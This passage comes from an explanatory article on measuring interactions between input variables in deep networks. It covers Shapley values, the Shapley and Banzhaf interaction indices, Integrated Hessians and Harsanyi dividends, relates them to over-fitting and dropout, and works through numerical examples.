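# Interactions between input variables in deep networks, and their link to over-fitting and dropout

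## Over-fitting, dropout and the Shapley value

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through successive layers of simple units. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, to reduce the errors. The output seldom depends on each pixel or word separately. In the sentence "he is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean a novice, though neither word means that alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) use this sentence in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* to illustrate an interaction, a joint effect of several variables on a network's output.

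Researchers have studied whether interactions between inputs can show what a network has learned, when it has over-fitted (learned its training examples in a way that fails on new ones), and why dropout (switching off random units during training) reduces over-fitting. Most of the evidence comes from one research group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which measures interactions with tools from cooperative game theory. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) studied the question independently in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, using a statistical decomposition instead of game theory.

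### Over-fitting and the generalisation gap

A network over-fits when it does well on its training data and clearly worse on new data of the same kind. This difference in performance is the generalisation gap. A classifier that labels 99% of its training images correctly and 80% of new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points.

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, explain that over-fitting arises because a network with enough units can usually fit a small training set almost perfectly with many different settings of its weights. Each setting gives different predictions on new data, and almost all of them do worse there than on the training set. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, add that with limited data, many of the complicated relationships a network learns are sampling noise, present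 in the training set by chance but missing from test data, even when both sets come from the same distribution.

### Dropout as a procedure

Dropout acts on a chosen layer or on the inputs. Its main setting is the dropout rate p, the probability of setting a unit to zero. For each training example, it works as follows.

1. For every unit in the layer, draw a random number that is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1−p, independently of the other units.
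2. Multiply each unit's output, its activation, by its own draw. A unit that draws 0 passes nothing on to the next layer.
3. Divide the surviving activations by 1−p.
4. Compute the network's output and its error from this thinned network, then send the error signal back through the same thinned network. Weights that the thinned network does not use get no correction from this example.
5. Draw again for the next example.

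At test time dropout is off. Every unit is active, and no rescaling takes place.

The division in step 3 keeps the average signal the same in training and in use. Suppose a unit has activation 2 and p is 0.5. During training the next layer receives 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, which is also what it receives at test time. Hinton and colleagues got the same result from the other end: they left the surviving activations alone in training and halved the outgoing weights at test time. Srivastava and colleagues describe both versions and call them equivalent, provided that the learning rate and the initial weights at each layer change to match. (Their p denotes the probability of keeping a unit, so their 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2.)

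A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights, and the full network at test time roughly averages their predictions. Hinton and colleagues show that a full network with a single hidden layer and a softmax output, which turns scores into class probabilities, computes exactly the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities. Deeper networks only approximate it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues directly averaged the predictions of randomly drawn thinned networks and needed about 50 of them to match the full network. Drawing more gave a slight improvement, well within one standard deviation.

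In early experiments by Hinton and colleagues, dropping half the units in one layer cut an image classifier's error on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, from 48.6% to 42.4%. On TIMIT, a speech benchmark, dropout cut the error from 22.7% to 19.7%. They had chosen the architectures for these tasks by how well each performed with dropout, which may have put the versions without it at some disadvantage.

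Too much dropout makes a network under-fit. Srivastava and colleagues varied the dropout rate in an MNIST network of fixed size. Test error stayed flat for rates between about 0.2 and 0.6, and reached 2.7% at a rate of 0.9. Training error was also high at such high rates, because too few units were active for the network to learn the task. A smaller generalisation gap is therefore weak evidence on its own that a method has helped, since the gap can also shrink when a network gets worse on both training and test data. The benefit of dropout also depends on the amount of data. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 training digits, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. The benefit grew with more data and later declined.

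### The co-adaptation motive

Hinton and colleagues designed dropout to prevent what they called co-adaptation, in which a feature detector is useful only alongside several other specific detectors. Each hidden unit is a feature detector that responds to some pattern in the layer below. In ordinary training, the correction to each weight depends on what all the other units are doing at that moment, so a unit can end up compensating for the errors of a few specific others. Such arrangements can fit the training set very closely and fail on new data. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations with other units.

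Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts, because the large plot works only if conditions stay as they were in rehearsal. Hinton and colleagues also point to naive Bayes, a classification method that trains each input feature separately to predict the label and then multiplies the predictions. With very little training data, it often beats logistic classification, which trains all the features to work together.

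Srivastava and colleagues hypothesised that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, but their direct evidence was thin. They trained two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on MNIST, each with 256 hidden units, one with dropout and one without. The units trained with dropout appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots, while single units in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. They took this difference as a demonstration that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, which they thought was probably the main reason it lowers test error. But they judged the features by eye, and the two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test data, so the clearer features did not come with better generalisation in this comparison.

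Zhang and colleagues point out that the early papers did not quantify co-adaptation, and propose measuring it by the pairwise interactions between units. Lengerich and colleagues also hold that most complex co-adaptations are interaction effects. Equating co-adaptation with interaction is plausible, but both groups assume it without testing it. Other researchers have explained dropout quite differently, for instance as extra training data or as approximate Bayesian inference.

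### A network as a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory studies players who can form coalitions and share what they earn. A game consists of a set of players, N, and a rule that assigns a value to every subset S of N. A trained network can be treated as a game in which the input variables are the players and the value of S is f(S), the network's score when only the variables in S are present.

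A network built for 784 pixels cannot accept 300, so masking replaces every variable outside S with a fixed baseline value and leaves those in S unchanged. The score is f(∅) when all variables are masked and f(N) when the input is intact. Zhang and colleagues use the average pixel value over all samples as the baseline for images, and zero for hidden activations. They divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid and treat each patch as one player to keep the number of players manageable.

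A variable that is already at its baseline value contributes nothing. For example, a patch of exactly average grey has no measurable effect, even if its greyness is what identifies the object. Similarly, many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, and a hidden unit that outputs zero is indistinguishable from a masked one. Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout makes activations sparser, with the mean activation falling from about 2.0 to about 0.7 in their autoencoders. A network trained with dropout may therefore show weaker effects among its hidden units partly because more of them output zero.

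The score has to be a single number. For a classifier, Zhang and colleagues usually use the output for the true class before the softmax. For networks with batch normalisation, which standardises activations across a batch of examples, they use the true-class output after the softmax, which is a probability. They also allow the loss, the error measure that training minimises, as the score. A helpful variable then has a negative contribution because it lowers the loss. Another option is the log odds of the true class, log(q/(1−q)), where q is the probability that the network assigns to that class.

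Whether variables seem to interact at all can depend on which of these scores is used. For example, in a two-class network, the log odds of the true class might start at zero and rise by 2 with each of two patches. On the log-odds scale, the patches don't interact, because each adds 2 whether or not the other is present. On the probability scale, the first patch raises the score from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second raises it only to 0.98, so the patches seem to overlap even though the network is the same. Zhang and colleagues divide interactions by the range of each network's scores before comparing networks. This puts the interactions in common units but doesn't remove the effect of the nonlinear relation between log odds and probability.

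### Inputs or hidden activations as players

Zhang and colleagues define the game at two levels. In the first, the players are inputs (pixels, patches or words), and the game is the whole network. In the second, the players are the activations in a hidden layer just before dropout is applied, and the game is the layers that follow. They measure interactions between hidden activations when comparing networks trained with and without dropout, and between image patches when comparing over-fitted with ordinary training samples.

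A finding about interactions between hidden units does not automatically hold for interactions between input variables, or vice versa. For example, a hidden unit might respond only when ten particular pixels are all bright. Dropout in that layer discourages the unit from depending on its neighbours, but the ten pixels still interact as strongly as before within it. Lengerich and colleagues distinguish Input Dropout, which sets input variables to zero, from Activation Dropout, which sets hidden activations to zero. The size of an interaction is the number of inputs involved in the first case and the number of hidden nodes in the second. The original co-adaptation explanation is about hidden units, so the hidden-layer game is the natural way to test it. The input-level game tests whether the network has learned brittle combinations of words or pixels.

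### The Shapley value

Given a game, how much of the total does each player deserve credit for? The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in the early 1950s, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it through a random queue. Line up the players in random order, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time. A player's value is the average amount by which the coalition's worth rises when that player joins. For a network with n variables this gives

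φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of variables that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The right-hand bracket is what i adds to the score when the members of S are already present. The left-hand bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly those members come before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, and the variables after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

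Zhang and colleagues list four properties that together single out this formula. Efficiency means that the values of all variables add up to f(N) − f(∅), the whole change in score. Symmetry means that two variables have equal values if they add the same amount as each other in every context. The dummy property means that if a variable adds a constant amount in every context, its value is that amount, which is zero if the variable never changes the score. Linearity means that if one game's score is the sum of two others, each variable's value is the sum of its values in those two games. Shapley names only symmetry, efficiency and additivity. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* also gives three axioms, but its efficiency axiom covers the dummy case by requiring that players who add nothing receive nothing.

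The uniqueness result settles how to divide up a given set of scores, but it doesn't show whether the baseline and the score were sensible choices. Exact calculation is also infeasible for most networks, since 256 patches have 2²⁵⁶ subsets, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so researchers estimate the average from a random sample.

The words "green" and "hand" give a two-player example, with the rest of the sentence left in place. Suppose the network's score for the meaning "novice" is 1 with both words masked, 2 with only "green" present, 1 with only "hand" present and 5 with both (the numbers are invented). "Green" adds 2 − 1 = 1 if it joins first and 5 − 1 = 4 if it joins after "hand", so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. "Hand" adds 1 − 1 = 0 if it joins first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two values sum to 4, the full rise from 1 to 5, as efficiency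 requires.

"Green" is worth 1 without "hand" and 4 with it, but the average of 2.5 doesn't show this difference. In one of Shapley's own examples, one player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove for nothing, so each player's Shapley value is 50 cents. Two players who each own something worth 50 cents by itself, with no gain from combining, also get 50 cents each. The Shapley values are the same in both games, but a measure of interaction has to capture the difference between them.

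## Measuring the interaction between two variables

Two variables interact when the presence of one changes what the other contributes to the score. Four runs of the network are enough to measure this in one context S, the set of other variables left unmasked. For variables i and j, the measure is

Δf(S,i,j) = f(S ∪ {i,j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S).

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) regroups the four scores into two differences. The first, f(S ∪ {i,j}) − f(S ∪ {j}), is what i contributes when j is present. The second, f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), is what i contributes when j is absent. Δf is the first minus the second, so it is the amount by which j changes the contribution of i. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so Δf is also the amount by which i changes the contribution of j.

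In "he is a green hand", the invented scores for the meaning "novice" were 5 with both "green" and "hand" visible, 2 with only "green" visible, 1 with only "hand" visible and 1 with both masked. Δf is therefore 5 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 3. "Green" adds 4 to the score when "hand" is visible and 1 when it is masked, a difference of 3. "Hand" adds 3 when "green" is visible and nothing when it is masked, which is also a difference of 3.

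### What the sign means

Δf is positive when the pair raises the score by more than the sum of what the two variables add separately, and negative when it raises the score by less. The same two words can have a negative interaction under a different score. Suppose the network scores the literal meaning "coloured green" and outputs 0 when both words are masked, 3 with only "green", 0 with only "hand" and 1 with both. Then Δf = 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2, because "hand" cuts the contribution of "green" from 3 to 1.

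Overlap also gives a negative value. For example, the two image patches that each add 2 to the log odds of a class have a Δf of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28 on the probability scale.

The sign of an interaction is harder to interpret when the variables lower the score. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained DistilBERT, a language model, to rate film reviews as positive or negative. Negative adjectives describing the same noun interacted positively because their effects overlapped. For example, if either adjective alone takes the score from 0 to −3 and both together take it only to −4, then Δf = −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 2. In the same model, "painfully" and "funny" had a large positive interaction in the phrase "painfully funny", although "painfully" counted as negative by itself. A positive interaction can thus come from redundancy or from a new joint meaning,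 and telling these apart requires looking at the variables' separate contributions.

### Averaging over contexts

A single context is seldom enough to measure the interaction between two variables, because they may interact in one context and not in another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, give the example of two eyes in a picture of a face. The interaction between the eyes depends on the rest of the face, and they should not interact when the rest is absent.

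Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, define an index that averages Δf over all contexts. With n variables, their Shapley interaction index for a pair is

I(i,j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δf(S,i,j),

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The bracket is the weight of each context, and the weights sum to 1. If "green" and "hand" are the only two players, the only context is the empty one and I(i,j) is 3.

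The index equals i's Shapley value when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. In the two-word game, "green" is worth 4 when "hand" is always present and 1 when it is always absent, so the index is 3. Simply removing "hand" from the ordinary game would lower the Shapley value of "green" from 2.5 to 1, a difference of only 1.5, because the ordinary value averages over orders in which "hand" comes before "green" and orders in which it comes after.

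Grabisch and Roubens derive the index from requirements like those behind the Shapley value. Linearity and symmetry carry over, and the dummy axiom requires that a player who adds the same amount in every context has zero interaction with every other player. An index that meets these three requirements must be a weighted sum of Δf over contexts, where each weight depends only on the context's size. A fourth, recursive requirement ties the weights to a way of valuing single players by requiring that the interaction of i and j equal i's value with j always present minus i's value with j always absent.

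If the value of a single player is the Shapley value, the result is the Shapley interaction index. Another choice is the Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other players the same weight, and it leads to the Banzhaf interaction index:

I_B(i,j) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻²) × Σ Δf(S,i,j).

The requirements on interactions do not favour the Shapley index or the Banzhaf index, so the choice depends on which properties single-player values should have. Shapley values always add up to the whole change in score, while Banzhaf values do not always do so. With Banzhaf values, merging two players into one gives a player whose value is exactly the sum of the two.

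### Splitting the index by context size

The Shapley interaction index has a convenient structure, which Zhang and colleagues set out in the technical note. Let I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) be the plain average of Δf over all contexts that contain exactly m other variables. Then

I(i,j) = [ I⁽⁰⁾(i,j) + I⁽¹⁾(i,j) + … + I⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾(i,j) ] / (n − 1).

Every context size m from 0 to n − 2 has equal weight. For small m, I⁽ᵐ⁾ measures how two variables interact when few others are present, and for large m, how they interact when nearly all the others are present.

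The technical note and several later papers call m the "order" of the interaction. This name can mislead because m counts the other variables present, whether or not they take part in the interaction. According to the note, when two other variables a and b are present, the measured interaction includes effects that need only i and j, effects that need i, j and either a or b, and effects that need all four. A large I⁽ᵐ⁾ at m = 100 may therefore come entirely from i and j alone. Separating these contributions requires group effects, which assign a part of the score to each exact set of variables.

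### A worked example

Consider a network with four input variables and the score

f = 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃x₄,

where each x is 1 if the variable is present and 0 if it is masked. Variables 1 and 2 together add 2, and all four together add another 4. For the pair (1,2) there are four possible contexts.

| Other variables present | Context size | Δf | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
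| None | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The averages by context size are 2, 2 and 6. The Shapley interaction index is their mean, 10/3 (about 3.33). The Banzhaf index is the mean of the four values of Δf, which is 3. The Shapley index is higher because it gives the context where all the other variables are present a weight of 1/3, compared with 1/4 in the Banzhaf index.

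Grabisch and Roubens interpret the two weightings geometrically. Each x can take any value between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the variable is present. The interaction of variables 1 and 2 is then the second derivative of f with respect to x₁ and x₂, which is 2 + 4x₃x₄. The Banzhaf index is this derivative at the centre of the cube, where every variable is present with probability one half, which gives 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. The Shapley index is the average of the derivative along the diagonal from all variables absent to all variables present. On this diagonal x₃ and x₄ both equal λ, and the average of λ² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the index is 2 + 4/3 = 10/3.

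With four variables the two indices differ little, but with many variables they give weight to very different contexts. An image cut into 256 patches leaves 254 possible context patches for each pair. Under the Banzhaf weighting, each of these patches is present with probability 0.5, independently of the others, so about 96% of the weight falls on contexts with between 111 and 143 patches. Under the Shapley weighting, every context size gets equal weight, so the same range gets only 13%. A joint effect that needs ten particular variables adds a ninth of its size to the Shapley index of each pair among them, but only 1/256 to the Banzhaf index. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 draws its random subsets in the same way as the Banzhaf weighting. In their study of dropout, Zhang and colleagues found that the average interaction strengths under the two weightings were closely related over the course of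 training.

The split by context size can also be used to rebuild the whole score. Zhang and colleagues show in the technical note that the rise from f(∅) to f(N) equals what each variable adds by itself plus a weighted sum of all the I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), counting each pair in both orders. The weight of context size m is (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)), which falls steadily as m grows. In the example game, no variable adds anything by itself, and the six pairs together contribute 1 at size 0, 2/3 at size 1 and 13/3 at size 2, for a total of 6. With 256 patches, an interaction in an empty context has 255 times the weight of an equally strong one in a full context. A strong interaction at a large context size may therefore have little effect on the output, unless many pairs have similar interactions.

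### When opposite effects cancel

Because the index is an average of signed numbers, a value of zero does not show that two variables act independently. Replace the 4 in the example with −6:

f = 2x₁x₂ − 6x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Δf for the pair (1,2) is now 2, 2, 2 and −4 over the four contexts. The averages by context size are 2, 2 and −4, so the Shapley interaction index is 0 even though the pair interacts in every context. The Banzhaf index is 0.5 here, but it is not better in general, because with a coefficient of −8 it would be 0 and the Shapley index would be −2/3.

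Splitting by context size reveals the dependence in this game, but not in every game. In the game f = x₁x₂(x₃ − x₄), Δf for the pair (1,2) is 1 when only variable 3 is present, −1 when only variable 4 is present, and 0 in the other two contexts, so the average is 0 at every context size.

Studies usually report interaction strength, the absolute value |I(i,j)| averaged over many pairs. This keeps positive and negative pairs from cancelling, but each I(i,j) is already an average over contexts, so positive and negative values of Δf can still cancel within a pair. Averaging |Δf| over contexts would prevent this. In the game with −6, that average is 8/3 under the Shapley weighting.

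Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, noticed a similar cancellation inside larger groups of words, where some combinations interact positively and others negatively. They look for the divisions of the group into coalitions that give the highest and lowest total interaction, and take the difference between the two totals. For a single pair, this difference is |I(i,j)| again, because the two variables can only be kept together or apart. Opposite effects in different contexts can still cancel.

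A low average interaction strength is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. The network may have learned few dependencies between variables, or it may have learned dependencies that change sign with the context.

### Estimating the index for a real network

An image of 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, each with 2²⁵⁴ contexts. In their dropout study, Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 10 images and 80 pairs of patches. They estimated each interaction from 500 random samples by adapting an existing method for Shapley values. One way to get an unbiased sample is to draw a context size m at random from 0 to 254, choose m of the other patches at random, and compute Δf. Each sample takes four runs of the network, so 80 pairs need 160,000 runs.

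To choose the number of samples, Zhang and colleagues repeated the estimate several times on the same image and measured its instability. They defined instability as the average difference between two repetitions divided by the average size of the estimate. It fell below 0.1 with more than 500 samples on two trained image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11.

This check covers only the error from the random choice of contexts. The 80 pairs are about 0.25% of the pairs in one image, and a different 80 pairs or 10 images might give a different average. Taking the absolute value also introduces a bias, because sampling noise can make the estimate of an interaction too high or too low, and the absolute value turns both kinds of error into positive strength. Suppose a pair has an average interaction of exactly 0 and Δf has a standard deviation of 1 across contexts. With 500 samples, the estimated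 strength will still average about 0.036. A network whose Δf varies more between contexts will show slightly more strength for this reason alone, and repeating the measurement cannot reveal the bias because it is much the same each time.

Comparing networks also requires a common scale, since a network whose scores are ten times as large has interactions ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues divide each interaction by a measure of the network's output range. For a classifier with several classes, this measure is the gap between the true class's score and the mean score of the other classes, averaged over training images. For a binary classifier with a single output, it is the difference between the average scores of positive and negative examples.

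The division removes differences in scale, but the divisor also depends on how well the network has fitted the data. If one network separates its training classes more widely than another, its normalised interactions are smaller even when the raw interactions are equal. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues normalise by the gap of each image instead. If two images have the same raw interaction, the one that the network classifies by a narrower margin then has the larger normalised interaction.

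They also used the index to map interactions within photographs of faces, taking 100 samples for each pair of neighbouring patches. Patches on the face usually interacted more strongly with their neighbours than patches in the background did. This would be expected of a network that uses facial features, so it makes the measure somewhat more plausible. To compare interaction strengths at different context sizes, they grouped the sizes into five bands, each covering a fifth of the full range.

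### Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians

Another way to measure the interaction between two variables is to take the second derivative of the score with respect to both. This derivative is the rate at which the score's sensitivity to one variable changes as the other changes. The Hessian matrix contains these derivatives for all pairs. Computing it needs no masking, but it describes the network only near the input at which it is computed.

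Janizek and colleagues point out two failures of the raw Hessian. First, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, however strongly its inputs interact. Second, the raw Hessian misses interactions where the output has levelled off. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the XOR function, which is high when exactly one of two features is on and low when both or neither are. The output was flat around every data point, so the Hessian was zero there. Masking still detects the interaction. If the high output is 1 and the low output is 0, Δf is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

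Their alternative, Integrated Hessians, adds up second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that assigns each input a share of the score by adding up first derivatives along the same path. Because that share is itself a smooth function of the input, the method can be applied to its own result, which shows how much input j accounts for the importance of input i. For two different inputs the formula is

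Γ(i,j) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

To use it on a ReLU network, Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a similar function with a rounded corner. They do not need to retrain the network.

In the example game f = 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃x₄, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, the second derivative for the pair (1,2) is 2 + 4x₃x₄. The raw Hessian is the value of this derivative at the input, which is 6. Integrated Hessians gives 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 = 0.75. The Shapley interaction index for the same pair is 3.33.

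The low value of 0.75 follows from a rule called completeness. The Γ values over all ordered pairs, including each variable paired with itself, must add up to the total change in score, which is 6 here. Janizek and colleagues consider this important because the scale of an interaction is otherwise hard to interpret. By contrast, the Shapley interaction indices of the six pairs in this game add up to 10. A drawback of completeness is that half of a purely joint effect can end up in terms that Janizek and colleagues interpret as the main effects of single variables. For a product x₁x₂ with a total value of 1, Integrated Hessians assigns ¼ to each of the two orders of the pair and ¼ to each variable paired with itself.

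Zhang and colleagues computed all three measures on a network trained to classify MNIST digits, using SoftPlus throughout. The average strengths, in units of 10⁻⁴, were 5.09 for the raw Hessian, 0.81 for Integrated Hessians and 5.76 for the Shapley interaction index. They attribute the differences to the measures' definitions, and calculations on simple products support this. The Shapley index is 4 times the Integrated Hessians value for a product of two variables, 5.3 times for four and 7.2 times for six. The observed ratio of 7.1 is within that range, so the definitions alone could explain the gap between these two measures.

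The closeness of 5.09 and 5.76 means little, because the raw Hessian has different units. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the first layer's weights changed to match, the raw Hessian would shrink by a factor of 65,025 while the other two measures stayed the same. Comparing averages also doesn't show whether the same pairs score highest on all three measures, which would be a more useful test.

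Janizek and colleagues tested methods for measuring interactions on artificial data with ten inputs and a label made of 20 known pairwise terms. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest and retrained the network to see how fast its error rose. In the main text, they report that Integrated Hessians did better than every existing method on all five types of interaction they tried. In the caption to their results for one type, however, they make an exception for the sampled Shapley index, which they note takes far more computation. They estimated that computing this index for all pairs of 500 inputs in 1,000 examples would take about 1,000 hours, even at 200 samples each. Because the labels contained only pairwise terms, the test does not show how the methods compare when larger groups of variables act together.

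### How the baseline changes the result

Masking replaces a variable with a baseline value that represents its absence, and the measured interaction depends on this baseline. For a network that multiplies two pixels, f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of b for both, Δf is (x₁ − b)(x₂ − b). If the pixels are 0.2 and 0.8, a black baseline of 0 gives 0.16 and a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives −0.09. The sign changes because mid-grey lies between the two pixel values, while black lies below both.

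Changing the baseline can also shift interactions from one context size to another. In a product of three variables, x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the pair (1,2) has a Δf of 1 when variable 3 is present and 0 when it is masked. With a baseline of 0.5, Δf is 0.25 when variable 3 is present and 0.125 when it is masked, so masking variable 3 now halves the interaction instead of removing it.

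Published studies have used different baselines. In the dropout study the baseline for images was the average pixel value, but for language models Zhang and colleagues replaced masked words with vectors of zeros. Deng and colleagues describe the average of each variable as the typical choice. Janizek and colleagues consider any single baseline hard to justify, and when the choice is difficult they average over several from the training set. Interaction strengths measured with different baselines are not directly comparable, even for the same network.

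Small contexts are also a problem for images. A picture with 250 of its 256 patches greyed out looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the network's score may depend more on the input's odd appearance than on the few visible patches. The Shapley weighting gives these nearly empty contexts as much weight as nearly full ones.

The difficulty is greater when the variables are hidden activations and we compare networks trained with and without dropout. A network trained with dropout has adapted to having activations set to zero at random, while one trained without it may produce erratic outputs when activations are zeroed, which would inflate its Δf. Part of any measured difference in interaction strength could come from this difference in adaptation. Dividing by the output range does not correct for it, because Zhang and colleagues compute that range on unmasked inputs.

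## Effects that belong to larger groups of variables

Group effects give every set of variables its own number, which separates what a pair does by itself from what it does only as part of a larger group. The example is again the game f = 2x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃x₄.

### The Harsanyi dividend

The standard group effect is the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi's work on bargaining in the early 1960s. The dividend of a set S is what remains of the score when only S is present, after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups inside S. For one variable it is f({i}) − f(∅). For a pair it is f({i,j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅), which is Δf in the empty context. For three variables it is

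H({1,2,3}) = f({1,2,3}) − f({1,2}) − f({1,3}) − f({2,3}) + f({1}) + f({2}) + f({3}) − f(∅).

The signs alternate because each subtraction removes too much. Taking away the three pair scores removes every single-variable effect twice, so the single scores go back in, and this restores the fully masked score once too often. The same inclusion and exclusion works for any set:

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T),

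where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the order of the effect as |S|, the number of variables in the group.

In the example game, the pair {1,2} has a dividend of 2. Adding variable 3 leaves the score at 2, so the group {1,2,3} has a dividend of 2 − 2 = 0, and so does {1,2,4}. All four variables together score 6, the groups {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2} score 2 each, and every other subset scores 0, so the dividend of the full group is 6 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 4. The dividends of 2 and 4, calculated from the scores alone, match the two terms of the formula.

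The dividends of all groups inside a set T add up to f(T). Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, point out that no other set of numbers does this for every T. The measures of the previous sections share out these dividends in different ways. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members, so variable 1 gets 2/2 + 4/4 = 2. The Shapley interaction index of a pair adds up the dividends of all groups that contain the pair, each divided by the group's order minus 1. For variables 1 and 2, that is 2/1 + 4/3 = 10/3, as before.

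### Two meanings of "order"

When the variables in S are present, the interaction of i and j is the sum of the dividends of every group made up of i, j and any members of S. In their dropout study, Zhang and colleagues average this over all contexts of size m and obtain

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = Σ C(m,q) × J_q(i,j), for q from 0 to m.

J_q is the average dividend of groups that contain i, j and q other variables, and C(m,q) is the number of ways to choose q variables out of m. A pair's interaction at context size m therefore combines the effects of groups of 2 to m + 2 variables. For variables 1 and 2 in the example game, the interaction at context size 2 is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 6.

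The number of groups rises steeply with m. At m = 100, the sum includes one pair, 100 groups of three, 4,950 groups of four and 161,700 groups of five. The groups of four alone would produce an interaction of 6 if their average effect were about 0.0012.

The term "high-order interaction" therefore means different things in different papers. In the dropout study and the work of Deng and colleagues, it means an interaction between two variables while many others are visible. Ren and colleagues and Lengerich and colleagues use it for an effect that needs many variables at once.

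I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the same for every m if variables interact only in pairs. It changes with m if larger groups have effects that do not average to zero, so comparing its values across m can reveal those effects.

### The AND-OR model

A dividend behaves like a logical AND because it contributes only when every member of its group is present. In Li and Zhang's example, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". Dividends are poorly suited to redundant variables. In another of their sentences, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognise sky, representing this takes 1,023 dividends of alternating sign.

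Li and Zhang therefore add OR effects, which contribute when at least one member of the group is present. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, note that an OR effect is an AND effect with the masked and present states swapped. With a set T of variables visible, the combined model predicts

h(T) = constant + Σ A(S) over groups entirely inside T + Σ O(S) over groups with at least one member in T,

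where A(S) and O(S) are the AND and OR effects of the group S.

For n variables, this gives about 2 × 2ⁿ possible effects to explain 2ⁿ scores, one for each masked input, so infinitely many combinations fit perfectly. Any way of splitting each score into two parts produces such a combination, with ordinary dividends computed from the first part and OR effects computed from the second by a mirrored version of the same formula. Li and Zhang choose the split that minimizes the total absolute size of the effects. This criterion comes from the lasso, a regression method that tends to set most coefficients to zero. They also allow a small error in each score, so the fit can drop effects that only account for tiny fluctuations.

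In the previous section's example, either negative adjective alone takes the score from 0 to −3, and both together take it to −4. Dividends describe this with −3 for each word and +2 for the pair, a total size of 8. The combined model can fit the same scores with a total size of 4, using either −1 for each word and an OR effect of −2, or an OR effect of −3 and an AND effect of −1. Both fits are exact, but only the first gives each adjective an effect of its own.

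Perfect reproduction therefore follows from the algebra and would hold even for a table of random numbers. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), from the Shanghai group, partly concede this in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*. They write that matching every masked output is "not the ultimate guarantee" that the effects are faithful to the network, because different splits give different effects. Evidence about a network has to come from how few effects it needs and whether the same ones recur.

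### How many effects a network needs

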